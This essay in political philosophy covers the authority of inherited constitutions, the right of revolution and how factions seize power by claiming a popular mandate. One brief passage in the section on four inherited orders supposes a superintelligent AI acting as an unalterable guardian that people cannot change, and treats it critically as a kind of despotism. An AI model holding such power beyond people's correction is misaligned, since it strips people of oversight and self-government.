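Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790, a few days after Jefferson's letter reached him. He divided a political society's acts into three kinds: constitutions, laws that a legislature cannot freely revoke because they contain promises, and ordinary laws, which it can.

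Madison worried that a government people revised often would lose the prejudice in its favour that comes with age, which he thought even the most rational government might need. He also worried that regular revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist. And if a constitution expired on a fixed date unless society renewed it, the country might find itself in an interregnum, with no lawful government.

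All three worries are about practice. Madison said they applied however sound the doctrine might be "in Theory", so he was not disputing the claim that the dead have no authority over the living. The fear of an interregnum is the most serious, because whatever obstructs repeal would also obstruct renewal. The hereditary house in the example above could reject any new constitution that abolished it and wait for the old one to expire. But a country could avoid this danger by keeping the old constitution in force until voters approve a new one. The argument from age is weaker, because habit protects bad constitutions as well as good ones.

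For promises such as public debts, Madison attacked the principle itself. He argued that nature may give the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and the living owe something for the improvements they enjoy. People may also borrow for the sake of later generations, as when they repel a conquest whose evils would have lasted for generations. Madison thought the Americans had borrowed for their revolution largely to benefit posterity. In his view, fairness requires only that the living not pay more than they received.

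This is a good answer to Jefferson on debt, but harder to extend to constitutions. Somebody still has to bear the cost of a debt, and a later generation can pay it off. Americans who repaid the war debt had done their share for independence, and did not also owe the founders a Senate with two members from each state. Gratitude for a well-designed constitution may be a reason to think carefully before changing it, but it isn't a reason to believe one cannot change it.

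Madison's objections to letting ordinary laws expire were also practical. Most property rights depend on such laws. If the laws lapsed together every nineteen years, people who wanted the old distribution of property would fight those who wanted a different one. Land would lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour speculators.

He saw no escape from these consequences except the usual doctrine of tacit assent, by which people accept an established constitution unless they positively dissent. Like Rousseau, he held that majority rule depends on an earlier unanimous agreement. If newcomers cannot join that agreement tacitly, either each must join it expressly on reaching adulthood, or society must pass every law again unanimously whenever somebody comes of age.

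Jefferson's theory is vulnerable to Madison's argument because his nineteen-year limit depends on the majority binding everyone else. But Madison shows only that Jefferson needs tacit assent too, not that anyone has given it. David Hume had ridiculed the idea of tacit assent in 1748, comparing it to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

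Silence is better evidence of assent when objecting is safe and has some chance of success. A generation that can amend its constitution but does not has shown at least that it can tolerate it, though its silence shows much less if amendment would need the agreement of people who profit from the existing rules. The doctrine of tacit assent therefore works best for constitutions that are fairly easy to change, which are also the ones Jefferson had the least reason to complain about.

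Madison still wrote that it would give him "singular pleasure" to see the United States announce the principle, as a curb on the burdens that the living impose on their successors.

### Burke, Paine and the French plan for revision

The public argument began later in 1790, when Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, published his *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. Some English admirers of that revolution held that the events of 1688 had given the people a right to choose their own governors. Burke replied that in 1689 Parliament had submitted itself, its heirs and its posterity for ever to the new royal line. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Paine answered that this Parliament could bind itself and its electors but had no authority over people who did not yet exist. He mocked the "vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave".

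Paine agreed with Jefferson that one generation has no right to bind the next, but his view of old laws was closer to Madison's. He wrote that a law stays in force because nobody has repealed it, and that people take the failure to repeal it as consent, so his argument did not require laws to expire on a set date.

Burke's better argument is that one person's reasoning is worth little compared with the experience stored in institutions that many generations have used and corrected. He called the living "temporary possessors and life-renters", who must not ruin what they will have to pass on. This is very close to Jefferson's usufruct, a right that traditionally includes a duty to preserve the property, so by Jefferson's own analogy the unborn have a claim on the living. But the claim is to receive something in good condition, and Burke himself said that a state needs some means of change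 to survive. If nobody may alter a constitution, later generations cannot use their experience to correct it, so Burke's argument gives little support to founders who want to make theirs permanent.

The French Convention wrote Paine's principle into law. Article 28 of the Declaration of Rights of June 1793 says that a people always has the right to review, reform and change its constitution, and that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. About 1.8 million voters approved the accompanying constitution, but in October the Convention suspended it until peace returned, and it never took effect.

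The mathematician and philosopher Condorcet had written an earlier draft of the constitution, which the Convention did not adopt. Like Jefferson, he thought the dead had no right to bind the living, but he proposed a different remedy. Citizens could start a process for calling a new convention at any time, and the legislature would have to call one in the twentieth year after the constitution's adoption. The convention would put its proposals to the people, and the old constitution would stay in force until they accepted a new one.

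Condorcet's plan meets most of Madison's objections. It leaves no gap between governments and does not let property laws lapse. It also answers part of Jefferson's complaint about repeal, because nobody in power can stop the question from being raised. But later generations would still have to act to get rid of the old rules, and a faction might control the convention.

Several American states ask voters at fixed intervals whether to call a constitutional convention, and their experience gives little support to the fear that regular revision must stir up factions. New York asks every twenty years, and in 2017 about 83% of those voting on the question said no. Some of them probably feared what a convention might do more than they liked the existing constitution, but they had a choice that most people who inherit a constitution never get.

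### Does a constitution tie a people's own hands?

Modern defenders of inherited constitutions mostly no longer argue that people consent to a constitution by not objecting to it. The political theorist Stephen Holmes began his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future, then argued that some constraints increase what people can do. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks.

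Holmes's main point is that a large group cannot decide anything until it has settled its procedures for deciding, and it will never get to taxes or schools if it has to keep reopening that question. By establishing elections, a legislature and freedom of speech, founders make it possible for their successors to govern themselves. According to the notes on the essay at adambrown.info, Holmes holds that later generations protect democratic deliberation by accepting the constitution as an inheritance.

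Holmes can tell someone born fifty years after the founding that she needs some settled procedure and this one is already in place, without pretending that she agreed to it. This is a reasonable answer, but it covers only part of a constitution. It explains why she should accept known election dates and majority decisions in the legislature, but not why three-quarters of the states must agree before she can change the date, or why her generation should be unable to tax land because the founders owned a lot of it. It also gives her no reason to reject a different procedure that would work equally well, if she and others can move to it in an orderly way.

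Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, denied in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that constitutional limits are self-binding at all. Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared only a moment of weakness, but citizens who argue about free speech or property are usually sober and still disagree. Waldron imagined Bridget, a woman torn between religious beliefs. One day she chooses a strict faith, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, with orders never to return it. Later her doubts revive and she asks for the books. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side in her argument with herself rather than protecting her real will from a lapse.

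Bridget locked her own library, but when a constitution's framers are dead and their grandchildren want to do what it forbids, the restriction is not obviously self-imposed. Waldron accepts that a community has to settle on some procedure, but he distinguishes choosing how to decide from ruling out certain decisions in advance. Only the first is necessary for democracy, so Holmes's best argument survives but does not support most of the conclusions people had hoped to draw from it.

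Jon Elster, whose *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) had made self-binding a popular model for constitutions, later had similar doubts. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. A party that expects to lose the next election, for example, has a strong reason to write its tax policy into the constitution and present this as prudence. Elster still thought that framers sometimes bind themselves, but the comparison with Ulysses cannot show that they have done so in any particular case. The founders' sincerity also makes little difference to later generations, who are bound either way.

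### Commitment over time

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld traces the mistake to the idea that people are free only when they follow their present will. In his 1998 article *The Moment and the Millennium*, he observes that Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living is in the present tense and allows no inheritance between generations. He developed his alternative in *Freedom and Time* (2001), where he argues that people govern themselves by making commitments and keeping them, sometimes against their present wishes. A person who did only what she wanted at each moment could never write a book or raise a child. In his view, a people also governs itself this way, using a written constitution to record its commitments and hold itself to them.

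Rubenfeld's account improves on the Ulysses model because a commitment need not be a defence against madness. It also explains why a generation may be proud of keeping a promise it found inconvenient. But a woman who stays up late to finish her book remembers deciding to write it and can decide to give it up, while someone born after the founding remembers no such decision. The founders' commitment can be that person's own only if they all belong to one people that lasts through time, and only if that person's membership is strong enough to carry obligations.

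Membership sometimes carries obligations of this kind. A country that signed a treaty in 1950 cannot ignore it just because its voters have changed, and most people accept that a state may owe compensation for wrongs committed before they were born. But in those cases somebody outside the country has a claim. When a people has made a commitment only to itself, as Sieyès noticed, it is hard to see who could complain if everyone now wanted to drop it. The better cases for Rubenfeld are those in which a minority relied on the promise, like the settlers who joined the town on condition that it would never tax them for another church. Their grandchildren may have a claim against the majority's grandchildren, but it comes as much from their own interest in religious freedom as from the promise.

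### Ferrara's people across generations

In *Sovereignty Across Generations*, the Italian philosopher Ferrara (2023) gives the most developed account of a people that includes the dead and the unborn. He builds on John Rawls and argues against populist leaders who treat the latest election result as the will of the people. In his view, the people across all its generations is the author of the constitution. The electorate is only the living part of that people, and as an electorate it is a constituted power like any other.

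Ferrara (2024), in *The Sequential Texture of Democracy*, contrasts two ideas of sovereignty. On the *serial* view, which he attributes to Jefferson and Rousseau, each generation in turn holds all of it. On the *sequential* view, which he defends, all generations share it, so the living have only a portion, which they exercise through elected representatives. Another institution, usually a high court, must act as trustee for the people as a whole and strike down acts of the living that conflict with the whole people's will.

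Ferrara (2025), in *Intergenerational Reciprocity and Sequential Democratic Sovereignty*, argues that the living may still amend the constitution, but only in ways that every generation of the people could accept. This condition, which Ferrara calls vertical reciprocity, permits amendments that preserve or extend individual autonomy and rules out those that reduce it. Ferrara uses it to support Rawls's view that a constitution's essential elements are implicitly unamendable. A generation could lengthen a senator's term, for example, but it could not abolish freedom of religion, even by unanimous vote.

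Francesca Pasquali objected that this leaves later generations with less freedom than the founders had. Ferrara replied that the founders were not completely free either, because they had to work out which constitution suited their people's existing sense of justice. He also argued that constitutional essentials are more like the rules of chess, which create the game, than like traffic laws, which restrict freedom. The rule against moving a castle diagonally, for example, does not take away a player's freedom, because it is part of what makes the game chess.

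The comparison with chess does not fit people born under a constitution, because a chess player chooses to play and can stop. Players have also changed the rules of chess. The queen gained its present powers only in the fifteenth century, and the people who adopted the new move did not think they had stopped playing chess. Similarly, if a generation rewrites a constitutional essential and continues to govern itself by elections and law, it is a matter of opinion whether the old project has ended or continued in a new form.

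On Ferrara's account, the court attributes to everyone, including people born after the founding, a commitment that nobody could reasonably reject. He does not claim that these later generations actually consented. This is a sensible way to handle members who are dead or unborn, but it changes the basis of the constitution's authority. If religious freedom binds a woman born today because no reasonable person could reject it, it would bind her just as much if the founders had never mentioned it. Nor does the fact that the founders wrote a provision give her a new reason to accept it if she could reasonably reject it. Michelman (2024), in *Political liberalism, dualist democracy and the call to constituent power*, makes the point by asking why anyone should care who set up a country's constitution if it is fully democratic now and morally in order.

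Ferrara suggests an answer in his reply to another critic. He imagines a despot who imposes a just constitution and then uses doctored history to persuade later generations that their ancestors made it. He thinks we would hesitate to call the result a legitimate democracy, because the story isn't true. The example shows that a false claim of popular authorship is a serious wrong. But the citizens could put it right by learning the truth and voting freely on whether to keep the constitution. They lack a decision of their own, and even a genuine decision by their ancestors would not give them one.

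Critics have also asked whether the living and the dead can share power on equal terms. *Constituent power in political liberalism* (2024), a comment on Ferrara's book, concludes that his theory allows moderate change but in effect binds all future members of the people. Lever (2025), in *The Transgenerational Demos*, doubts that "reciprocity" is the right word for relations between generations. She argues that we may owe our predecessors gratitude, but we can no longer harm them as we can harm people who come after us. She cites a 2021 German ruling that lax limits on emissions unfairly shifted burdens on to future generations. She says the duty not to shift burdens in this way does not depend on whether future people treat their own successors well.

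Lever also questions the choice of a court as trustee. Judges depend on others to enforce their rulings, and politicians can impeach them, pack their courts or cut their budgets, so they too face the pressures of the present. Ferrara admits such failings but compares judges to referees, arguing that a biased referee is a reason to recruit a better one, not to let the players referee themselves. This does not quite answer Lever's objection. Players can look up the rules, but nobody can ask the dead and the unborn whether the court has reported their will correctly, and a living majority that disagrees with the judges has no way to appeal.

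None of these theories shows that people born after a founding owe obedience to the founders as such. Holmes gives them a reason to accept some working procedure, and Ferrara gives them a reason to respect basic rights, but both reasons would also apply under a constitution the living had written themselves.

### How long constitutions last

The political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the law professor Tom Ginsburg collected data on more than 900 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2005. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), they count a constitution as ended when a country replaces or suspends it. They classify a change of any size as an amendment if reformers claim to be following the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they do not.

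They estimate that half of all constitutions end within nineteen years. This matches Jefferson's figure only by coincidence, because he based his on the deaths of voters, while constitutions often end in coups, wars and changes of regime. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an article from the same project, reports an average of about 32 years in western Europe but only 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa, with fewer than one constitution in five reaching the age of fifty. For much of the world, then, constitutions that change too often have been a bigger problem than constitutions that nobody can change. Frequent replacement does not mean that the people are getting their way, since a general who abolishes a constitution gives the living no more say than its founders did.

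Upheavals such as a change of regime make a constitution more likely to fall, but its design also matters. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions last longer if they are inclusive, flexible and detailed. Inclusive constitutions give a wide range of social and political groups a part in making them and a reason to keep them. The predicted lifespan is 14 years for the least inclusive and 69 for the most. Flexible ones are easier to adjust by formal amendment or judicial interpretation. Detail seems to help because drafters who negotiate at length settle more disputes in advance and are more committed to the result.

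These are correlations, and peaceful countries may find it easier both to write inclusive constitutions and to keep them. Still, the finding on flexibility makes sense, since people who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it. The finding also counts against many founders' assumption that a constitution lasts longer if it is hard to change. A constitution that people can revise without great difficulty may provide some of the stability Madison wanted and some of the say Jefferson wanted for each generation.

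Judicial reinterpretation may well explain why the United States Constitution, an apparent exception, has lasted since 1789 despite being very hard to amend. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton count such reinterpretation as a form of flexibility, and American courts have done a great deal of it. Jefferson, however, wanted a majority of the living to revise their constitution, and in the United States nine judges do much of that work.

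## When may people overthrow a constitutional order they inherited?

Even if people owe their founders no obedience, they may do wrong by overthrowing the constitutional order they inherited, because revolutions kill people and sometimes install something worse. A right of revolution is a moral right to overthrow a government or constitutional order by unlawful means. Because of these dangers, most of its defenders hold that people have this right only when their rulers have committed a grave wrong, a condition that does not apply to constituent power.

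The difference matters most for a constitution that nobody alive chose and that works tolerably well. Suppose a country has had fair courts and regular elections for eighty years, and most citizens now want to replace its powerful presidency with a parliamentary government. Sieyès would let the nation make the change by any procedure it liked. A defender of the right of revolution would say the citizens have no reason to take up arms, because no president has abused anyone.

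These answers are compatible because Sieyès asked who has the authority to replace a constitution, while the defender asks when people may use force to do it. Citizens may have a right to a new constitution but no right to shoot a policeman to get it. The difficulty begins if they choose the change peacefully and the president sends troops to stop them.

### Locke on government as a trust

John Locke defended revolution in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Its last chapter, *Of the Dissolution of Government*, begins by distinguishing a society from its government. In his account, people first agree to form one society, and the majority then sets up a legislature. If the government falls, the society normally survives and can create a new government.

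In Locke's view, rulers hold their power in trust, to protect people's lives, liberties and possessions. A ruler can dissolve the government by changing the legislature, for example by preventing it from meeting or by altering elections without the people's consent. A ruler or legislature can also break the trust by seeking absolute power over people's lives and property. Either way, power returns to the people, who may choose new rulers, a new form of government or both. Locke argues that they needn't wait until the tyranny is complete, because they would then have to become slaves before they could protect their liberty.

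Locke considers the objection that this doctrine would cause constant rebellion. He answers that people will revolt if their rulers mistreat them, whatever anyone teaches them, and that most people tolerate bad laws and serious mistakes, acting only when "a long train of abuses", all tending the same way, reveals a design against them. He adds that rulers who use force against the law are the real rebels, and that warning them is the best way to prevent rebellion. These are good replies where there is tyranny, but the slowness to revolt that Locke finds reassuring also protects bad constitutions. He admits that people find it hard to correct even the "original defects" of their government.

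Somebody must also judge whether the rulers have broken their trust. Locke says that the people shall judge, because whoever appoints a trustee must be able to dismiss him. If the ruler rejects their judgment, nobody on earth can decide between them. They can only appeal to heaven, by which Locke means war, and each injured party must decide for himself when to do so. Locke thus extends the right to judge from the whole people to anyone with a grievance, though he expects isolated rebels to fail until the harm becomes general. In Rhode Island, both Dorr and Governor King could have used this argument.

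Locke's most important passage for an inherited constitution comes at the end of the Second Treatise. He writes that once a society has given lawmaking power to an assembly and its successors without a time limit, the people cannot take it back while that government lasts, unless the rulers forfeit it. This is almost the reverse of Sieyès's doctrine. Under Locke's rule, the citizens who want a parliamentary government would have to persuade their existing legislature.

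Locke's theory is also weak on injustices that no ruler committed. Rhode Island's landowning rule excluded most white men without anyone breaking a promise. Locke knew of a similar problem in England, where ruined towns still sent members to Parliament, and he wanted the king to correct it. A follower of Locke could argue that a legislature breaks its trust when it refuses for years to fix such a rule. That seems fair, but it makes neglect a ground for revolution, whereas Locke wrote mainly about rulers who grasp at power.

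Thomas Jefferson followed Locke closely in the Declaration of Independence. He too wrote of a "long train of abuses" and of people being "more disposed to suffer" than to right themselves, and he listed charges against George III to prove a pattern. But the Declaration's right to alter or abolish applies to "any Form of Government" that defeats its purpose, which can happen without anyone betraying a trust. The right could therefore apply to the Rhode Island charter.

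The Declaration of Independence adds that it is imprudent to change long-established governments for "light and transient causes". It leaves unclear whether people who act for a trivial reason lack the right or merely use it foolishly. On the second reading, Jefferson was already close to Sieyès's view that a nation may change its constitution whenever it wishes.

### Kant's denial of a right to revolt

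Immanuel Kant held that subjects have no right to rebel even against a tyrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* explains that he thought rights require a state. If two neighbours disagree about a boundary and each enforces his own view, each imposes his will on the other. A state can settle the dispute under laws that bind them both, so people have a duty to live in one. Rebels destroy that common authority and put their own judgment in its place.

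Kant argues in *Theory and Practice* (1793) that a *legal* right to rebel is a contradiction. If somebody could lawfully coerce the head of state, the head of state would not really be the head, and the chain of superiors would never end. A law that authorised the people to resist would make them rulers of the government they are supposed to obey. And if the people and the government disagreed about whether the time for resistance had come, no higher judge could decide.

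Kant treated the social contract as a test of laws, not as a historical event. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, as with a law that creates a hereditary ruling class. A law passes the test if the people could agree to it, even if they would now refuse. Kant leaves the lawmaker to apply this test. Subjects who think a war tax unnecessary must pay it, because the war might be unavoidable. If the tax exempted some landowners and burdened others of the same class, subjects could protest but would still have to obey.

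Kant allowed some resistance short of revolt. A parliament may refuse the government money, and a person may disobey an order that conflicts with "inner morality". If a revolution succeeds, everyone must obey the new rulers as they obeyed the old. He argued that the French Revolution began lawfully, because Louis XVI had handed sovereignty to the people's representatives by summoning the Estates-General. For Kant, then, a constitution binds people because it provides a working legal order, even if the living never chose it and its founders had no right to impose it.

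One reply to Kant is that a constitution could supply the missing judge between the people and their government. Beck's *Kant and the Right of Revolution* quotes a note in which Kant condemns force that doesn't rest on a legally valid judgment. This suggests that a people could lawfully resist if an authorized body had found the government in breach of the constitution. Sieyès's constitutional jury might have made such findings, though a determined tyrant would abolish the jury before it could rule.

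Another reply is that some regimes are too bad to count as states in Kant's sense. The same note makes an exception for acts that could never occur in a civil union, such as assassination and forcing people to adopt a religion. Arthur Ripstein, a modern Kantian, distinguishes despotism, in which law exists without freedom, from barbarism, in which force rules without law or freedom. Nazi Germany was a case of barbarism. People who fight such a regime are not destroying a lawful condition, because the regime never provided one.

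The philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepts that there is no right to revolt but argues that a good person may sometimes revolt anyway. Someone who cares about justice cannot always stand by while officials use the institutions of justice to destroy people's rights. Anyone who revolts must act on their own responsibility, without a public verdict in their favor.

Korsgaard's reply seems the best because it keeps what is right in Kant's argument. No law can settle every dispute about whether the law has failed. But letting the ruler decide makes him a judge in his own case, which is no better than letting the people decide. Kant's argument is much stronger when a government works tolerably well. If citizens destroy it because they prefer another, they force their choice on neighbours who disagree and who until then had a court to protect them.

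### Necessity, proportionality and success

Buchanan (2013) complained in *The Ethics of Revolution and Its Implications for the Ethics of Intervention* that recent work on just war had not yet explicitly dealt with revolutions. He concentrated on what he called a Resolute Severe Tyranny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Revolution*, he defined this as a regime that persistently violates the basic human rights of large parts of the population, is wholly undemocratic and cannot be reformed. The entry then discusses whether revolutionary violence against various regimes could meet the usual conditions for going to war.

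Violence is necessary only if no less harmful means would work. Strikes, protests and civil disobedience may bring down a regime that allows no lawful change, and the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. Violence clearly fails this condition when people can amend the inherited constitution within a few years.

Proportionality compares the harm of fighting with the good it would do. Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that political rights matter less than life and limb, so revolution is wrong against a regime that denies people only the vote. Suppose a revolt would kill 5,000 people and win the vote for five million. Jeff McMahan suggests that many lesser wrongs can together outweigh a smaller number of grave ones. Critics can reasonably doubt that winning the vote for any number of people could outweigh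 a death.

McMahan argues more convincingly that a regime that denies people the vote usually backs its refusal with a threat. If people assert their rights peacefully and the police shoot them, the regime is responsible for the escalation. The same reasoning applies when a president sends troops against a peaceful constitutional convention. The delegates have no right to start shooting to get a new constitution, but once the soldiers open fire, delegates who fight back are defending their lives as well as a political claim.

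Revolutionaries' chance of success depends heavily on how organised they already are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the American colonists, who could organise through their legislatures, with the mutinying soldiers and striking workers of the early Russian Revolution, who acted separately. Without such organisation, rebels may defeat a regime and then be unable to keep order.

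Sreenivasan (2024) argues that it is wrong for a minority with no reasonable prospect of success to revolt, but that this has no bearing on whether the government is legitimate. So if founders have made an order impossible to overthrow, its strength may be a good reason not to fight it but does not give it a right to rule.

### Risks for people who never agreed

A revolution endangers people who never asked for one. A small group usually starts it and claims to act for everyone, but a tyrannical government is unlikely to allow a vote that would test that claim. Soldiers may then shoot villagers who wanted only to stay out of the conflict.

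People could authorise a revolt in advance, much as a patient can say who should decide for her if she becomes unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Turkish law that, on its reading, let the army depose a government that abandoned secularism. The example is discouraging because the army used the law to justify its 1980 coup, and parliament narrowed it in 2013.

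The theologian Nigel Biggar proposes that revolutionaries represent the people if they are committed to the common good and act effectively to achieve it. An objection in the encyclopedia is that being committed to a person's good, and good at promoting it, doesn't give anyone authority to risk that person's life. This objection is strong, and it would apply equally to founders who imposed a constitution for the benefit of later generations. Some philosophers don't require revolutionaries to have authority in very disorganised conditions, provided that the leaders work to create institutions through which people can give or refuse it.

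Revolutionaries also have to persuade people to take part when each would be safer at home. They often resort to coercion, and the regime responds in kind. In *The Ethics of Revolution and Intervention in Revolution*, Buchanan (2025) considers how revolutionaries typically handle such problems and what this implies for foreign intervention. He also distinguishes starting a revolution from joining one. Even if nobody should have started the war, a person may have good reason to join it to defend her neighbours.

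Doing nothing also puts bystanders at risk, and they never agreed to the tyranny any more than to the revolution. If the government is already killing people, revolutionaries can reasonably argue that both courses endanger people who had no choice. That argument is much less plausible under a tolerable constitution, because bystanders have more to lose and revolutionaries can usually ask them what they want.

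### Writing the right into law

Article 35 of the French Declaration of 1793 says that when the government violates the people's rights, insurrection is "the most sacred of rights and the most indispensable of duties". It gives this right to the people and to "each portion" of the people, without saying how large a portion must be or who decides whether a violation has occurred, so the residents of a few streets could claim it. France left the article out of the declaration it adopted in 1795.

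Article 10 of New Hampshire's 1784 constitution gives the people a right of revolution. They may reform the old government or establish a new one if the ends of government have been perverted, public liberty is in manifest danger, and every other remedy has failed. The article also describes the doctrine of non-resistance to arbitrary power as "absurd, slavish, and destructive of the good and happiness of mankind". Pennsylvania's constitution of 1790, by contrast, gave its people a right to alter, reform or abolish their government in whatever manner they thought proper, which is close to constituent power as Sieyès described it.

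The German Basic Law separates the right to defend a constitution from the power to replace it. Article 20(4), added in 1968, gives all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This right does not extend to people who want a different constitution. Article 146 says that the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. This does not depend on anyone having done wrong, but Article 146 does not authorise violence.

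Suppose a German government held a rigged referendum and announced that a new constitution had replaced the Basic Law under Article 146. Opponents could argue that Article 20(4) allowed them to resist because the people had not decided freely. If the referendum had been fair, the resisters would be obstructing the people. The two articles work together only if people can tell a fair referendum from a rigged one. Article 146 sets out no procedure for adopting a new constitution, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether such a constitution would have to respect the principles that the Basic Law protects from amendment.

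### Who adopts these clauses

Ginsburg, Lansberg-Rodriguez and Versteeg (2013), in *When to Overthrow your Government*, looked for a right to resist in every national constitution written between 1781 and 2011. Early in that period, when there were few constitutions, about a quarter had one. The share then stayed near 5% for over a century, and rose to about 10% in the 1980s and 20% by 2011.

Supporters of democracy might adopt a clause on when people should resist their government, to discourage future rulers from abusing their power. A citizen who protests alone is likely to be arrested, but if the constitution defines when people should resist, many may act together. Soldiers who have just seized power have a different reason to adopt such a clause, because it makes their coup look rightful.

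The study found support for both explanations. A recent transition to democracy raised a country's yearly probability of adopting the right by about 1.5 percentage points, and a recent coup raised it by about 0.9. The effect of coups came from Latin America, where it was 2.2 points; elsewhere it was not statistically significant. These are correlations. The researchers also defined the right broadly, counting clauses that only let citizens resist rebels against the state and a few that declare support for peoples fighting colonialism. The 20% figure therefore overstates how many constitutions let people overthrow their own government.

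It is harder to say whether the clauses change what happens. Ginsburg and colleagues describe how soldiers began destroying ballot boxes at a polling station during an election in Ghana in 2000. A lawyer read the right to resist over the radio, the radio station kept repeating it, and within hours voters had chased the soldiers away. Fidel Castro relied on a similar clause at his 1953 trial in Cuba for attacking a barracks, but the court convicted him. In Honduras in 2009, President Manuel Zelaya and the politicians who had removed him both cited the same article on insurrection, which provided no way to settle who was right.

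El Salvador's 1983 constitution made insurrection obligatory if a president violated the ban on succeeding himself. In 2024, Nayib Bukele won a second consecutive term with about 85% of the valid votes, after judges his party had appointed allowed him to run. No insurrection followed, and obeying the clause literally would have meant rebelling against a president most voters had chosen.

### Four inherited orders

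Suppose that most people living under each of four kinds of order clearly want to replace the constitution they inherited. A tyrannical order kills and imprisons opponents and blocks reform. An unjust but stable order, such as Rhode Island's under its charter, denies many people a say without mass violence. A just but unchosen order protects rights and permits amendment, but nobody alive voted for it. A protective but unalterable order, such as guardianship by a superintelligent AI, keeps people safe and treats them well but gives them no way to change its basic terms.

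The last case is the hardest. Locke argued that people cannot give a ruler absolute power over their lives, because they do not have that power themselves. He would therefore reject a protector with unlimited power, however kindly it governed. But if the protector always respected strict limits on its power, his rule against taking power back would count in favour of leaving it in place.

Kant calls a government that treats its subjects like children, even out of benevolence, "the greatest conceivable despotism". In the same essay he denies that a people could validly fix its religious doctrines for ever and stop its descendants from correcting them, but he gives those descendants no right to revolt. Buchanan's conditions suggest a similar result for a different reason. If reform is impossible, force is easier to defend as necessary, but a war against a protector that harms nobody would still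 be very hard to justify as proportionate.

| Inherited order | Sieyès | Locke | Kant | Buchanan and just-war theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrannical | The people may replace it | Revolution, even before the tyranny is complete | No right to revolt, though some Kantians make an exception for regimes without law | Revolution, if necessary, proportionate and likely to succeed |
| Unjust but stable | The people may replace it | Revolution only if the rulers have broken their trust | Public criticism and reform by the ruler | Strikes and disobedience first; philosophers disagree about force |
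| Just but unchosen | The people may replace it | Change through the existing legislature | Public criticism and reform by the ruler | Peaceful replacement, but no violence |
| Protective but unalterable | The people may replace it, and a ban on change is void | Revolution if the protector has absolute power; otherwise probably not | No right to revolt, although paternal rule is despotism | Peaceful resistance; violence is very hard to justify |

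## How does a faction take power by claiming to speak for the people?

A justified revolution and a seizure of power can both begin with the announcement that the old institutions have failed the people and the people must now decide. In a seizure, a faction takes lasting control of a state and presents its own act as the people's. The faction may be a party, a group of officers or a president with his advisers. It may also be popular, which makes the seizure easier.

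### The usual sequence

Leaders who use this method usually begin by declaring the existing institutions unrepresentative. The charge is persuasive because it is often true. Two parties may have divided control of the courts for decades, or a legislature may have taken the vote away from the poor. The remedy these leaders propose is better evidence of their aims than the charge is. Anyone who objects to a legislature's membership can demand early elections, but a leader who wants to take over the state will argue that no election under the present rules could help.

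The leader then claims a mandate that stands above the constitution. He has typically won an ordinary election, and he treats votes for one office as permission to redesign all the others. Officials who resist seem to be defying the voters, although voters may have elected them too. In his speeches and decrees, he begins to cite the people as the source of his powers instead of the constitutional article that grants them.

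Next the leader calls a vote that the constitution does not provide for. If judges forbid it, they seem afraid of the people, and if they allow it, they concede that a vote can override the rules they enforce. Opponents lend the vote credibility by campaigning, but a boycott may leave the leader with 90% of the ballots. An observer can check who wrote the question, what happens if the answer is no, and whether the result needs a minimum turnout.

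If the plan includes an elected assembly, its promoters also write the election rules. Few voters study the size of districts or the number of names they may mark, yet such details can give a faction with a modest majority of votes nearly all the seats. Anyone can check for this afterwards by comparing the faction's share of votes with its share of seats.

The new body is supposed to draft a constitution, but it starts by dismissing judges or closing the legislature. Its members argue that if they may abolish a court, they may certainly suspend one. They can also deal with their opponents separately, since judges may hope to survive by abandoning the legislature. Drafting a constitution does not require dismissing judges, so these acts are hard to explain innocently.

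Finally, the faction makes its control harder to undo. The new constitution may lengthen the president's term or let him run again, but appointments often matter more, because friendly judges and election officials will supervise every later vote. By this stage few independent officials are left to object. Observers can still check whether the faction obeys the constitution it has just written.

The order varies, and some leaders skip steps. Louis-Napoleon closed the French legislature before he called a vote, and Tunisia's president did not use an assembly.

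### Sieyès, Bonaparte and the plebiscite of 1800

By 1799 Sieyès was one of the five directors who governed France under the constitution of 1795. He wanted to replace it, but the legislature had to propose a revision three times, at least three years apart, before anyone could call a revising assembly. The regime's claim to represent the voters was already weak, because its supporters had thrown out well over 200 elected deputies in 1797 and 1798.

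Sieyès looked for a general to help him and settled on Napoleon Bonaparte. On 9 November the upper house, alarmed by reports of a Jacobin plot, moved both houses out of Paris to Saint-Cloud and put Bonaparte in command of the troops. The lower house shouted him down the next day, and soldiers cleared the hall. That evening a small group of the remaining deputies gave power to three provisional consuls: Bonaparte, Sieyès and Sieyès's fellow director, Roger Ducos.

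The partners soon quarrelled over the new constitution. An old narrative history, *From the 18th Brumaire (9th of November, 1799)*, describes Sieyès as wanting to give France institutions and Bonaparte as wanting to govern it as a master. Bonaparte refused the largely ceremonial post Sieyès designed for him and became First Consul, with real control of the government. Sieyès's ideas survived mainly where they weakened elections. Citizens voted only for lists of eligible people, from which a senate picked the legislators. Sieyès helped choose the first senators and became the senate's president, although ten years earlier he had argued that people who write a constitution should not sit in the legislature it creates.

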